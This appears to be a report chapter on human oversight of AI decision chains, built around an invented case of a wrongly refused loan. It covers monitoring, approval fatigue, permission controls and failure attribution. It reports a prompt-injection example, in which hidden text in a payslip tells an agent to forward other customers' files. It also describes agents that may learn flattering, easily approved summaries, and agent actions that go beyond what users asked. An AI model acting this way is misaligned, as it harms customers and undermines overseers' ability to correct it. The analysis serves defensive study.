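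If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the radiologist received an alert to look again, which they could accept or dismiss. The alerts caught some of the radiologists' oversights. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the system. It compared radiologists using the system with radiologists working without AI, so it doesn't show how the software would have done alone or how many of its mistakes the radiologists corrected.

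Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

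In lending, the best argument for human review is therefore that a person may have information the system lacks. Researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, argue from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. They did not measure whether reviewers made those decisions more accurate. But the claim is plausible for an applicant whose income dipped because she was on parental leave, if the model has only her income figures and the loan officer can ask her about the dip.

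### Can a weak safeguard make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when reviewers leave the error rate unchanged. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool by promising that an official will check each result, and critics then argue about the official instead of asking whether the agency should use the tool. Green also warns that blame can shift to the official.

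Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan.

Whether Green is right about a particular system depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose a council's lawyers approved the document reader for hardship payments only because an official would sign each decision. If the official catches almost nothing, the council has adopted a faulty tool on the strength of a review that doesn't work, and claimants are worse off. If the council would have bought the tool anyway, a mediocre reviewer may still help some claimants.

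Green's argument is a strong reason to test reviewers before relying on them. A council could have its officials review 500 old applications with known answers and calculate both rates in a few weeks. The argument does not show that human review is useless, and it does not weaken the case for letting people respond to decisions about themselves.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

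Reviewers may also get worse over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice the more a system does, and so are less prepared when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and argues that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

Some argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a human supervisor can read them, and often asks for permission. The supervisor starts to approve requests without much thought and does less of the underlying work. Over time, the supervisor loses track of what the agent is doing and loses the skill to judge it. A loan officer who has not worked out an applicant's income by hand for two years may no longer notice that a part-time worker's payslip looks incomplete.

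Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the evidence for each step of its argument varies. In studies, experienced programmers have treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. That is evidence of shallow supervision, but it doesn't show that the programmers used to supervise better. The paper also cites an early study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

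A more direct measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared procedures done without AI before and after the clinics adopted it. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. The doctors were using an aid rather than supervising an agent, but the study measured their performance in real work.

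The further claim that agents could learn to exploit tired supervisors is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call the process a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approval. If a tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily approved summaries, which would make the next supervisor even less careful. Each step is plausible, and other research has found that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. But the loop would break if developers scored agents on whether the approved work was correct.

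One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only judges a document, whereas someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions and follow a plan while it runs. This explains why supervision is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. The argument would be much stronger with a study that measured how often the same supervisors caught errors and how often they wrongly overturned decisions, both at the start and after a year.

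### What might make reviewers better

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies without estimating how well each would work. One is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The officer would open Ana's documents, write down her income and only then see the figure of 2,100 euros. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this kind of design with 199 people, along with one that made them pause and one that made them ask for the AI's advice. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were shown a recommendation and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so a lender that asked its staff to choose the software might well end up with a less effective design.

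This helps only if the officer works from the original documents. A view based on the agent's summary isn't independent, because it already relies on the wrong income.

Planted test cases address a different problem, which is that people miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for target objects, as baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason. A lender could add invented applications with a missing payslip to an officer's queue, see how many the officer catches, and arrange a break or retraining if the number drops.

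The lender would have to plant correct decisions as well, because an officer tested only on errors could get a perfect score by overturning everything. It would also need many cases. An officer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so small tests can show that a team has a problem but can't fairly rank its members.

Rotation is cheaper. Officers could spend one day a week assessing applications without the software, which would give them practice and let the lender compare decisions made with and without it. Moving people between tasks may also reduce fatigue. The evidence for both is mostly general research on attention and skill, so a lender that tries them should measure the effect.

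Time per case is easy to monitor but can be misread. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when cases are more complex. An officer who signs forty refusals an hour has 90 seconds for each, barely enough time to open the bank statements. But if managers set a minimum of six minutes, officers can leave the file open while they do something else. Timing records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may reasonably worry that managers will use them to judge productivity.

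Giving officers time to read the documents costs money. If each review takes six minutes, an officer can review ten refusals an hour instead of forty. For a lender that turns down 50,000 applicants a year, reviewing all the refusals then takes 5,000 hours instead of 1,250. At 30 euros an hour, the extra time costs 112,500 euros, or 2.25 euros per refusal. That is small for a loan of 12,000 euros but might be hard to justify for a loan of 100 euros.

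## Where in the chain should people check and intervene?

A lender that gives its officers six minutes per file must also decide when in the process they review it. Ana's officer comes last, but the lender could put someone earlier in the chain, or have someone supervise the agent instead of reviewing individual applications.

### Five positions

| Position | What the person sees | What they can change | Cost | How it fails |
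|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions before a run | A list of tools, data and limits | What the agent can reach at all | Expert time at the start and after every change | Nobody foresees every case, so people grant too much |
| Approving single actions | One proposed action, such as a letter to Ana | Whether it happens, and sometimes its content | Seconds or minutes per action, plus waiting | People approve out of habit |
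| Watching live with power to stop | Actions as they happen | Anything that hasn't happened yet | Someone's full attention for the whole run | The agent works faster than a person can read |
| Handling escalated cases | Files that software marked as doubtful | The result in those files | Minutes per file, for a minority of files | Software doesn't mark its confident mistakes |
| Sampling afterwards | Finished cases and their documents | Future cases, and past ones if someone reopens them | Minutes per sampled file | The harm has already happened |

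Watching agents live scales badly. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn (one stretch of work in response to a user's message) lasts about 45 seconds. The very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to notes on the company's usage data at jc-aiwiki. A person who has to watch one agent for 45 minutes saves little work by using it, and with twenty agents they will mostly see alerts. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished, for instance if it has changed Ana's record but not yet drafted her letter.

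Escalation takes less staff time, but its effectiveness depends on what triggers it. The document reader may have read the 2,100 euros on Ana's first payslip correctly and with high confidence. A rule that escalates files when the reader's confidence is low would then have missed hers, while a rule that compares recorded income with bank deposits would have sent it to a person.

### One check early, or one at the end?

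Ana's chain has four pieces of software. Suppose the lender adds a fifth, a tool that tests each application against its written policy. Suppose also that each component does its own job correctly 98 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The share of applications that get through without any error is then

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, or 90.4 per cent.

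About 96 of every 1,000 applications contain at least one error, even though every supplier can truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy. Not all of these errors change the result; for example, misreading a figure by 20 euros rarely moves an applicant across the lender's threshold.

A person placed directly after the document reader compares one number with the payslips. Suppose they catch 90 per cent of the reader's errors and spoil 1 per cent of its correct figures, like the careful officer in the earlier example. A person at the end of the chain could catch errors from all five components. Suppose they catch 30 per cent of errors and spoil 5 per cent of correct cases if they read only the agent's summary, but match the careful officer's rates if they open every source.

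The table gives the number of applications per 1,000 that still contain an error. The last column describes a chain with almost the same overall accuracy, in which the document reader makes most of the mistakes.

| Check | All five components right 98% of the time | Reader right 92%, the other four 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98 |
| After the reader, with the payslips open | 89 | 37 |
| At the end, from the summary | 112 | 114 |
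| At the end, with every source open | 19 | 19 |

An early check helps a lot when one component is much weaker than the rest, but little when errors are spread evenly, because it can then catch only a fifth of them. The lender has to measure each component separately to tell which case applies, since its overall error rate is nearly the same in both.

Opening every source at the end is the hardest option to achieve, though it looks best. The officer can't check the bureau's score if the bureau keeps its reasoning secret, and rechecking all five components takes far longer than comparing a number with two payslips. A late correction also takes more work. Right after the document reader, someone can change 2,100 to 3,400 and let the chain continue, whereas at the end the officer has to send the application back through the risk model and the agent.

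Bank of Singapore already has people check its agents' work early in the chain. The agents read clients' tax filings and dividend statements and draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. People check the figures once the agents have assessed the financial documents, and reviewers approve the finished memo. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the case but gives no error rates for the bank's system.

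### When errors come together

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false, because a blurred scan can cause errors in both the document reader and the agent. The share of applications free of error would be 98 per cent if the five components always failed on the same 20 applications, but only 90 per cent if no two ever failed on the same one.

For components of a given accuracy, errors affect fewer applicants when they overlap, but overlapping errors can also get past a second check. Two officers who each catch 90 per cent of errors would together miss one in a hundred if they made mistakes independently. If both work from the agent's summary, they may miss the same ten in a hundred. Comparing the income with the bank deposits helps more than having a second language model read the same scan, because the deposits come from a different document.

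Clustered errors are also easier to find once somebody knows where they occur. If a tenth of applicants have deposits from two employers, the lender could have a person review only those files and catch most of the missed payslips.

### Limits outside the model

A check at any of these points is little use if the agent can avoid it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works on controlling what agents may do, treats a model's choice of tool as a proposal that separate software must allow before the tool runs. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes mandatory approval and interruption as constraints that an agent cannot bypass.

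The lender would start by writing down what the task needs. For Ana's application, the agent may read the files under her application number, query the policy tool and write one draft. It may not open other customers' files or send email, and its permission ends when the officer signs. Surapani and colleagues call a record like this an authorisation envelope. It limits the operations, data, recipients and duration, and how far the agent can pass its permission on to other agents. Ordinary permissions are much looser; a standard permission to read files, for example, doesn't specify which files the task requires or why.

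The next part is a policy enforcement point, software between the agent and its tools that can refuse a request. Suppose the agent's vendor has carelessly given it general access to the lender's mail server. An applicant uploads a payslip with hidden text instructing the agent to forward ten other customers' files to an outside address. Planting instructions in material a model will read is called prompt injection. The agent has a valid login, so the mail server would accept the message. The enforcement point checks the request against the envelope, which doesn't permit the agent to send anything, and refuses it.

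A written instruction not to send email is weaker than a technical block, because the model may misinterpret it or follow a hidden instruction instead. Anthropic relied on such written instructions before the Philadelphia tip. A technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the tip however the model interpreted "destructive".

An enforcement point close to the model can have information about the task, but the agent may have other routes to the tool. One at the mail server is harder to avoid, but it may receive only a valid login and an address. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of enforcement. Even these can miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps, such as reading Ana's salary and then typing it into a web search. Surapani and colleagues found no method in the work they reviewed that limits an agent's combined use of information to what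 the original task requires.

The lender must also be able to withdraw permission during a run. If Ana cancels her application at noon, the agent's login may still be valid until midnight, so the agent could keep collecting her data. Surapani and colleagues list other reasons to withdraw permission, including a change of model, a leaked password and an unusual pattern of requests. Once the lender withdraws permission, the enforcement point refuses the agent's next request. Withdrawal doesn't yet work reliably further along the chain, because the agent may already have copied data, queued requests or started other agents with their own permissions.

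### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the officer's screen shows "The agent wants to send a letter. Allow this action?" The officer can't tell from this who will get the letter, what it will contain or which documents it relies on. They can only guess whether the agent is generally reliable, and since it usually is, they click yes.

Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the operation, its destination and details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the permission it relies on. The approver should also be able to edit the action or narrow its scope. For Ana, a better request might read: "Send refusal to Ana Ruiz. Reason: monthly income of 2,100 euros. Source: one payslip. Bank statements not compared." The last two items would give the officer a reason to open her file.

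IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and leaving out long logs and raw data, which conflicts with giving the officer more detail. An officer who had to read a full page before each database search would soon stop reading. The lender can give more detail on each action if it asks the officer about fewer of them.

Who writes the request matters too. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a command will back up a database without changing the original. This helps people who can't read the command, but they then depend on the explanation being right.

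Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from this program, in case they contain a persuasive justification for a bad action. It also hides what the agent's tools return. When Anthropic included both, the program did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for.

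Human approvers usually read the kind of explanation that Anthropic withholds from its program. A lender could reduce the influence of these explanations by having separate software fill in the request from the case records and by showing the agent's reasons only afterwards.

### What people do when software keeps asking

The best figures on how often users approve AI actions come from Claude Code, which traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's description of auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

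A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user approves 97. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

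Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's checking program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate stayed flat as sessions got longer.

The results also show that a tired human adds little as a second check. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the program missed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands instead of the program's 937. If the testers had been as good on those commands as on the rest, they would have caught about sixteen. The commands that the program missed seem to have been harder for people too, and this overlap makes a second check weaker than you would expect from its overall catch rate.

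Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the published results omit how often testers refused harmless commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer protecting their own company's database might do better than 13.6 per cent. The fall over a session is harder to dismiss, because it compares people working under the same conditions.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they wanted. A lender might therefore have someone approve how an agent will handle a type of application, instead of each search it makes.

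Many users have stopped answering approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. About 62 per cent of users have either switched it off at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions that can control most of a computer. Almost half the users of the command-line version have written standing rules that automatically allow some of these commands, and many of the rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything.

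People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Blockchain News reported from Anthropic's February 2026 usage study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they let the agent work for longer and step in when something looks unusual.

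This may be a sensible way to direct attention, but the figures don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Programmers are also well placed to intervene because they understand the work, can often restore an earlier version, and usually see the result within minutes. A loan officer who refuses someone rarely sees the result that quickly.

### What the rules require of the deployer

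Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the developer and the market surveillance authority.

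The article doesn't specify where in the chain these people should be. Deployers may organise their own staff as they choose when they carry out the oversight measures the developer has indicated. Once the postponed duties apply, Ana's lender could probably comply by placing a trained officer at the end of the chain, provided the officer had real authority and the developer's instructions didn't require something else.

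Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the act but are not necessarily high-risk. A debt collector's agent that looks up employers might therefore fall outside Article 26 entirely. They also argue that the act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because companies build them to work largely without people. That criticism is strongest for rules that rely on someone following each output. The duty to suspend a dangerous system makes just as much sense for an agent, if the deployer can switch it off.

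Singapore's framework is voluntary and much more specific about agents. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends human approval at chosen points, such as before irreversible actions, final decisions in high-risk fields and behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to justify the approval in writing.

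| | AI Act, Article 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Voluntary guidance for organisations using agents |
| Responsible people | Deployer assigns oversight to particular people | Clear roles, with each agent linked to a user, department or supervising agent |
| Training | Necessary competence and training | Training in common failures, plus knowledge of the field |
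| Stopping | Suspend use if the system presents a risk | Halt the agent after serious alerts, and be able to take it offline |
| Checking the reviewers | Not specified | Track override rates and response times, and look for unusual reviewers |

PwC Singapore applies the advice on roles to an agent system that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for making sure the system is used properly and has suitable human oversight. A separate team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve the text.

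IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. This is safer than letting the agent continue, but the delay can still harm applicants. If the only authorised officer leaves at five on Friday, an applicant with a Saturday deadline will miss it, so the lender also needs a deputy who can make decisions when the officer is away.

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. IMDA warns that a low rate may mean people are approving without thinking, but a good agent would also produce a low rate. Planted test cases can distinguish between these explanations.

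### Do checks cancel the benefit of automation?

An obvious objection to human checks is that they use up the time companies buy agents to save. Checking does take time. Anthropic reports that teams that adopt auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the keenest teams may have been the first to adopt it.

The usual answer is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of request to its own IT support on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resolves 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later checks a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which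 include security changes.

Sorting the steps can free a lot of time for more important checks. Suppose the lender's agent takes twelve steps per refusal, and eleven of them only read files or edit a draft. Approving those eleven at ten seconds each takes 110 seconds per refusal, or about 1,500 hours a year for 50,000 refusals. In that time, reviewers could spend six minutes on each of around 15,000 refusals with the payslips open.

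Health care offers some of the best evidence that sorting can work. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which software first rated the risk. Two radiologists then read each scan with the highest rating, and one read each of the others. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so sorting doesn't explain all of the improvement. A person still read every scan in the trial, whereas people don't read every request that Dayos automates.

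Another way to save time is to let software approve routine actions and call a person when it runs into trouble. In auto mode, the checking program tells the agent to find a safer route whenever it blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands over to the user. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic advises against using the program as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

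Anthropic looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, though users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

A program like this would not have helped Ana. It checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and her lender did ask for refusals of people in the bottom fifth, so the letter was authorised even though it was wrong. Software that approves actions can stop an agent from emailing her file to a stranger, but finding her second payslip requires checking the facts.

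Sorting also goes wrong when the organisation considers only its own risks. A password reset looks fully reversible to an IT department, but if someone uses the new password to copy files, the copying can't be undone. A lender finds it hard to reverse a loan it has paid out, but it loses little by refusing one, and the applicant can apply again. It might well put approvals in the strict group and let the agent send refusals. Ana would sort them the other way round, because her daughter's course may be full by the time she has applied again.

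## Can anyone tell which part of the chain failed?

Once Ana proves that she earns 3,400 euros, the lender knows that its decision was wrong, but not which component caused the mistake. Until it finds out, the system will keep making the same mistake with other applicants who have two jobs. The answer should be in the trace, if the lender kept a good one, but experiments show that people and software often struggle to find a fault even when the trace is complete.

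### What the trace has to hold

An investigator needs more than a list of outputs to tell which part failed. For each step, the trace should show what the component received, which version was running, which tools it called and what they returned, what it passed on, and whose permission it used. It should also show which documents people opened, what they changed and when they signed.

Solozobov distinguishes between records that let someone replay a decision and records that let someone judge it. Replaying Ana's score gives 78 points again, but doesn't show whether 2,100 euros was the right figure to use. Even a full trace covers only what reached the system. If Ana had forgotten to upload her second payslip, the lender's logs could show her second job only if it appeared somewhere else, such as in her bank statements.

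Agents need two more kinds of record. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracing permission from a person down to each tool call, and separately tracing content back to its source. Suppose a refusal letter goes to the wrong address. The permission record shows that the officer approved it, and the content record shows that the agent took the address from an uploaded document instead of the customer file. An investigator with only the permission record might well blame the officer.

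### Finding the fault in Ana's refusal

A shortened trace of the invented refusal could look like this.

| Time | Component | Received | Did and passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Website | One file with two payslips, one with bank statements | Stored both files and sent them to the reader |
| 09:02:31 | Document reader, version 4.2 | Both files | Monthly income 2,100 euros; source: payslip on page 1; confidence 97% |
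| 09:02:33 | Credit bureau | Ana's name and date of birth | Score of 600 |
| 09:02:34 | Risk model, version 12 | 2,100 euros, score of 600, loan of 12,000 euros | 78 points, below the threshold of 90 |
| 09:02:52 | Agent, instructions version 7 | Points and recorded income | Called the policy tool, which replied "refuse below 90"; drafted a refusal. Permission: read this file, write one draft |
| 11:46:05 | Loan officer | Summary and draft | Opened no payslips or statements; signed after 70 seconds |

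The investigator starts with the letter and works backwards. The letter gives low income as the reason for refusal. The agent took that reason from the recorded figure, and it did receive an instruction to refuse from the policy tool. The risk model's arithmetic is right for the inputs it had (42 + 60 − 24 = 78), and Ana doesn't dispute the bureau's score. The document reader, however, received two payslips and cited only the one on page 1. This is the earliest step where the figure is wrong although the right information was available. To confirm that the error mattered, the investigator enters an income of 3,400 euros into the risk model and gets 104 points, well above the threshold.

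The record of what each component received is essential. If the trace held only outputs, the document-reading company could reply that the website had sent a single page, and the lender could not prove otherwise. The trace also shows that the officer had a chance to catch the error but didn't open the file. It can't establish which company is legally responsible.

### Why it is usually harder

Ana's case is easy because the disputed fact is a number on a page and every step left a record. But an agent can take a different path each time it runs, so rerunning it shows what it tends to do, which may differ from what it did the first time. The supplier may also have replaced version 4.2 of the reader by the time Ana complains. If the new version picks up both payslips, the lender can't reproduce the fault and may conclude there never was one.

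The document-reading company, the bureau and the AI laboratory also each keep their own logs, perhaps with different case numbers and deletion dates. Solozobov points out that a company running an agent can't compel a commercial model supplier to reveal how its model reached an output.

Asking the agent to explain itself is quick but unreliable, because a model can cite considerations that had no effect on its output. Solozobov would check such explanations against records made by ordinary software. If the agent writes that it compared Ana's income with her bank statements, the tool log shows whether it opened the statements, but not whether it used them.

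Sometimes the chain fails even though no component is faulty on its own. Suppose the reader records income after tax and the risk model is designed for income before tax, each as its manual describes. The lender will turn down people it should accept, but an investigator who checks each component against its own manual will find nothing wrong.

### When agents delegate

In April 2026, Solozobov argued that records designed for a single, bounded decision don't suit agents that hand work to other agents. He listed six kinds of evidence: a decision's context, logic, thresholds, signs of quality, overrides, and timing. He then rated how many of these each type of system produces without extra logging. Systems of written rules produce five, systems that combine a model with rules produce three, a model with a human reviewer produces one, and groups of agents that delegate produce none.

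A scoring model takes in data and returns a number, so one record can cover the whole event. A lead agent might instead have one agent assess Ana's employment and another her spending, and either could delegate further. The refusal of her application then results from many smaller decisions. The agents' instructions and working notes are scattered, and the system may discard them when the task ends. No single agent had all the information, so it is also unclear whose decision it was.

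Solozobov proposes that every agent record the task it received, its limits, the rules it checked and the work it handed on, with identifiers that link each record to the one above it. He estimates that this would make four of the six kinds of evidence partly available and none fully, and only if every supplier cooperated.

His ratings are one researcher's analysis, and he has not tested them on working systems. He rates two of the six kinds as partly recoverable from delegating agents even now, so "none" sounds worse than it is. He excludes single agents with a few fixed tools, such as the one at Ana's lender. The argument is still useful to a lender deciding how to build its chain, because the more freedom it gives its agents to delegate, the harder it will be to explain a refusal later.

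### How often can anyone find the responsible step?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete log doesn't establish why a run failed. Researchers have measured the size of this problem by giving models the logs of failed runs and asking them what went wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 such logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The researchers then tested several ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to identify the agent and the step. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5 per cent right) and best at finding the step when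 it read one step at a time (14.2 per cent right). Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would be right about 21 per cent of the time for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding the step.

A second benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can find every error in a run and identify its type. Experts labelled 841 errors in 148 traces of web research and software repair. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent for getting both place and type right. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full.

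Results improved a lot in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from, and then to trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one Who&When log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, another agent overlooked an entry in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method identified the second agent as the source of the error, as the human experts had. When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread, accuracy in identifying the exact step that failed fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent, which is a good reason to record hand-overs.

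Some of the progress comes from better methods, not just newer models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and its results were much better than the 2025 baseline's when both used GPT-4o.

| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184 from Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
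| Deshpande and colleagues, 2025 | 148 traces, most with several errors | Not measured | 11%, with the type of error also right |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 126 from Who&When, systems built by an algorithm | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 58 from Who&When, a system built by hand | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 184 from Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% |

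Accuracy falls steeply as runs get longer, which the 52.7 per cent average does not show. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step only 17.2 per cent of the time.

The 80.3 per cent in the last row should be read with caution. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, and *ReCast* (2026) explains that they were made by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that failed as a result. This labels the faulty step reliably without hours of expert argument, but an inserted error may look different from a natural one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on the reasoning in each step, without comparing it with other steps. The program still found 95 to 100 per cent of the faulty steps in the two agent systems that record reasoning.

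In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models not trained on the labels lost at most nine points. Deng and colleagues didn't train their models on the labels, so their result is probably less inflated, but it may still overstate how well the method would work on natural failures.

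Experts don't always agree on the right answer either. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) scores annotators' agreement on the critical step at 0.91 for customer service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as a sign that some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. If so, no method could reach 100 per cent on a test that accepts only one explanation for each failure.

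None of these benchmarks contains loan refusals, and a fixed chain of five components should be easier to search than a run of a hundred steps. But a lender shouldn't answer Ana's appeal by relying on a method that picks the wrong step almost half the time. These methods may be better at finding patterns across many runs. On the hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A lender could use such a method to decide which component to test first, then check that component's output against the documents.

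### Replace one step and run it again

The 2025 benchmark uses a counterfactual test to define the decisive error in a failed run. An error is decisive if the run succeeds once that step is corrected, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps following from the correction. If several errors pass the test, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

Ana's application would be approved if the document reader's output were changed from 2,100 to 3,400, or if the officer opened the payslips and sent the application back with the right income. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the rule selects the document reader's error because it came first. That is sensible for engineers, who usually want to fix a problem at its source, but the officer still made a mistake.

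Many methods don't rerun anything. Liao and colleagues, for example, ask a model to judge whether a correction would have saved the run. The protocol in *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state before the chosen step, puts in a different action and lets the same agent carry on, five times. It also replays the original action five times, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The effect of the correction is

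share of runs that succeed with the new action − share that succeed with the original action.

Suppose investigators want to know whether Ana's agent would have noticed the two employers if it had opened her bank statements first. With that change, the agent flags the problem in four out of five runs. It still flags the problem in one out of five runs with the original action, because it sometimes opens the statements later. The difference of 60 percentage points suggests that the missing check was an important cause, but with only five runs of each kind, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

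*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that rerunning from one step also redraws every later choice at random, so a different outcome may have come from one of those choices.

The test can also miss errors that overlap. Suppose the bureau has mixed up Ana's record with someone else's and reports a score of 440 instead of 600.

| Correction | Points for income, bureau score and loan | Total | Result |
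|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 + 44 − 24 | 62 | Refused |
| Income only | 68 + 44 − 24 | 88 | Refused |
| Bureau score only | 42 + 60 − 24 | 78 | Refused |
| Both | 68 + 60 − 24 | 104 | Approved |

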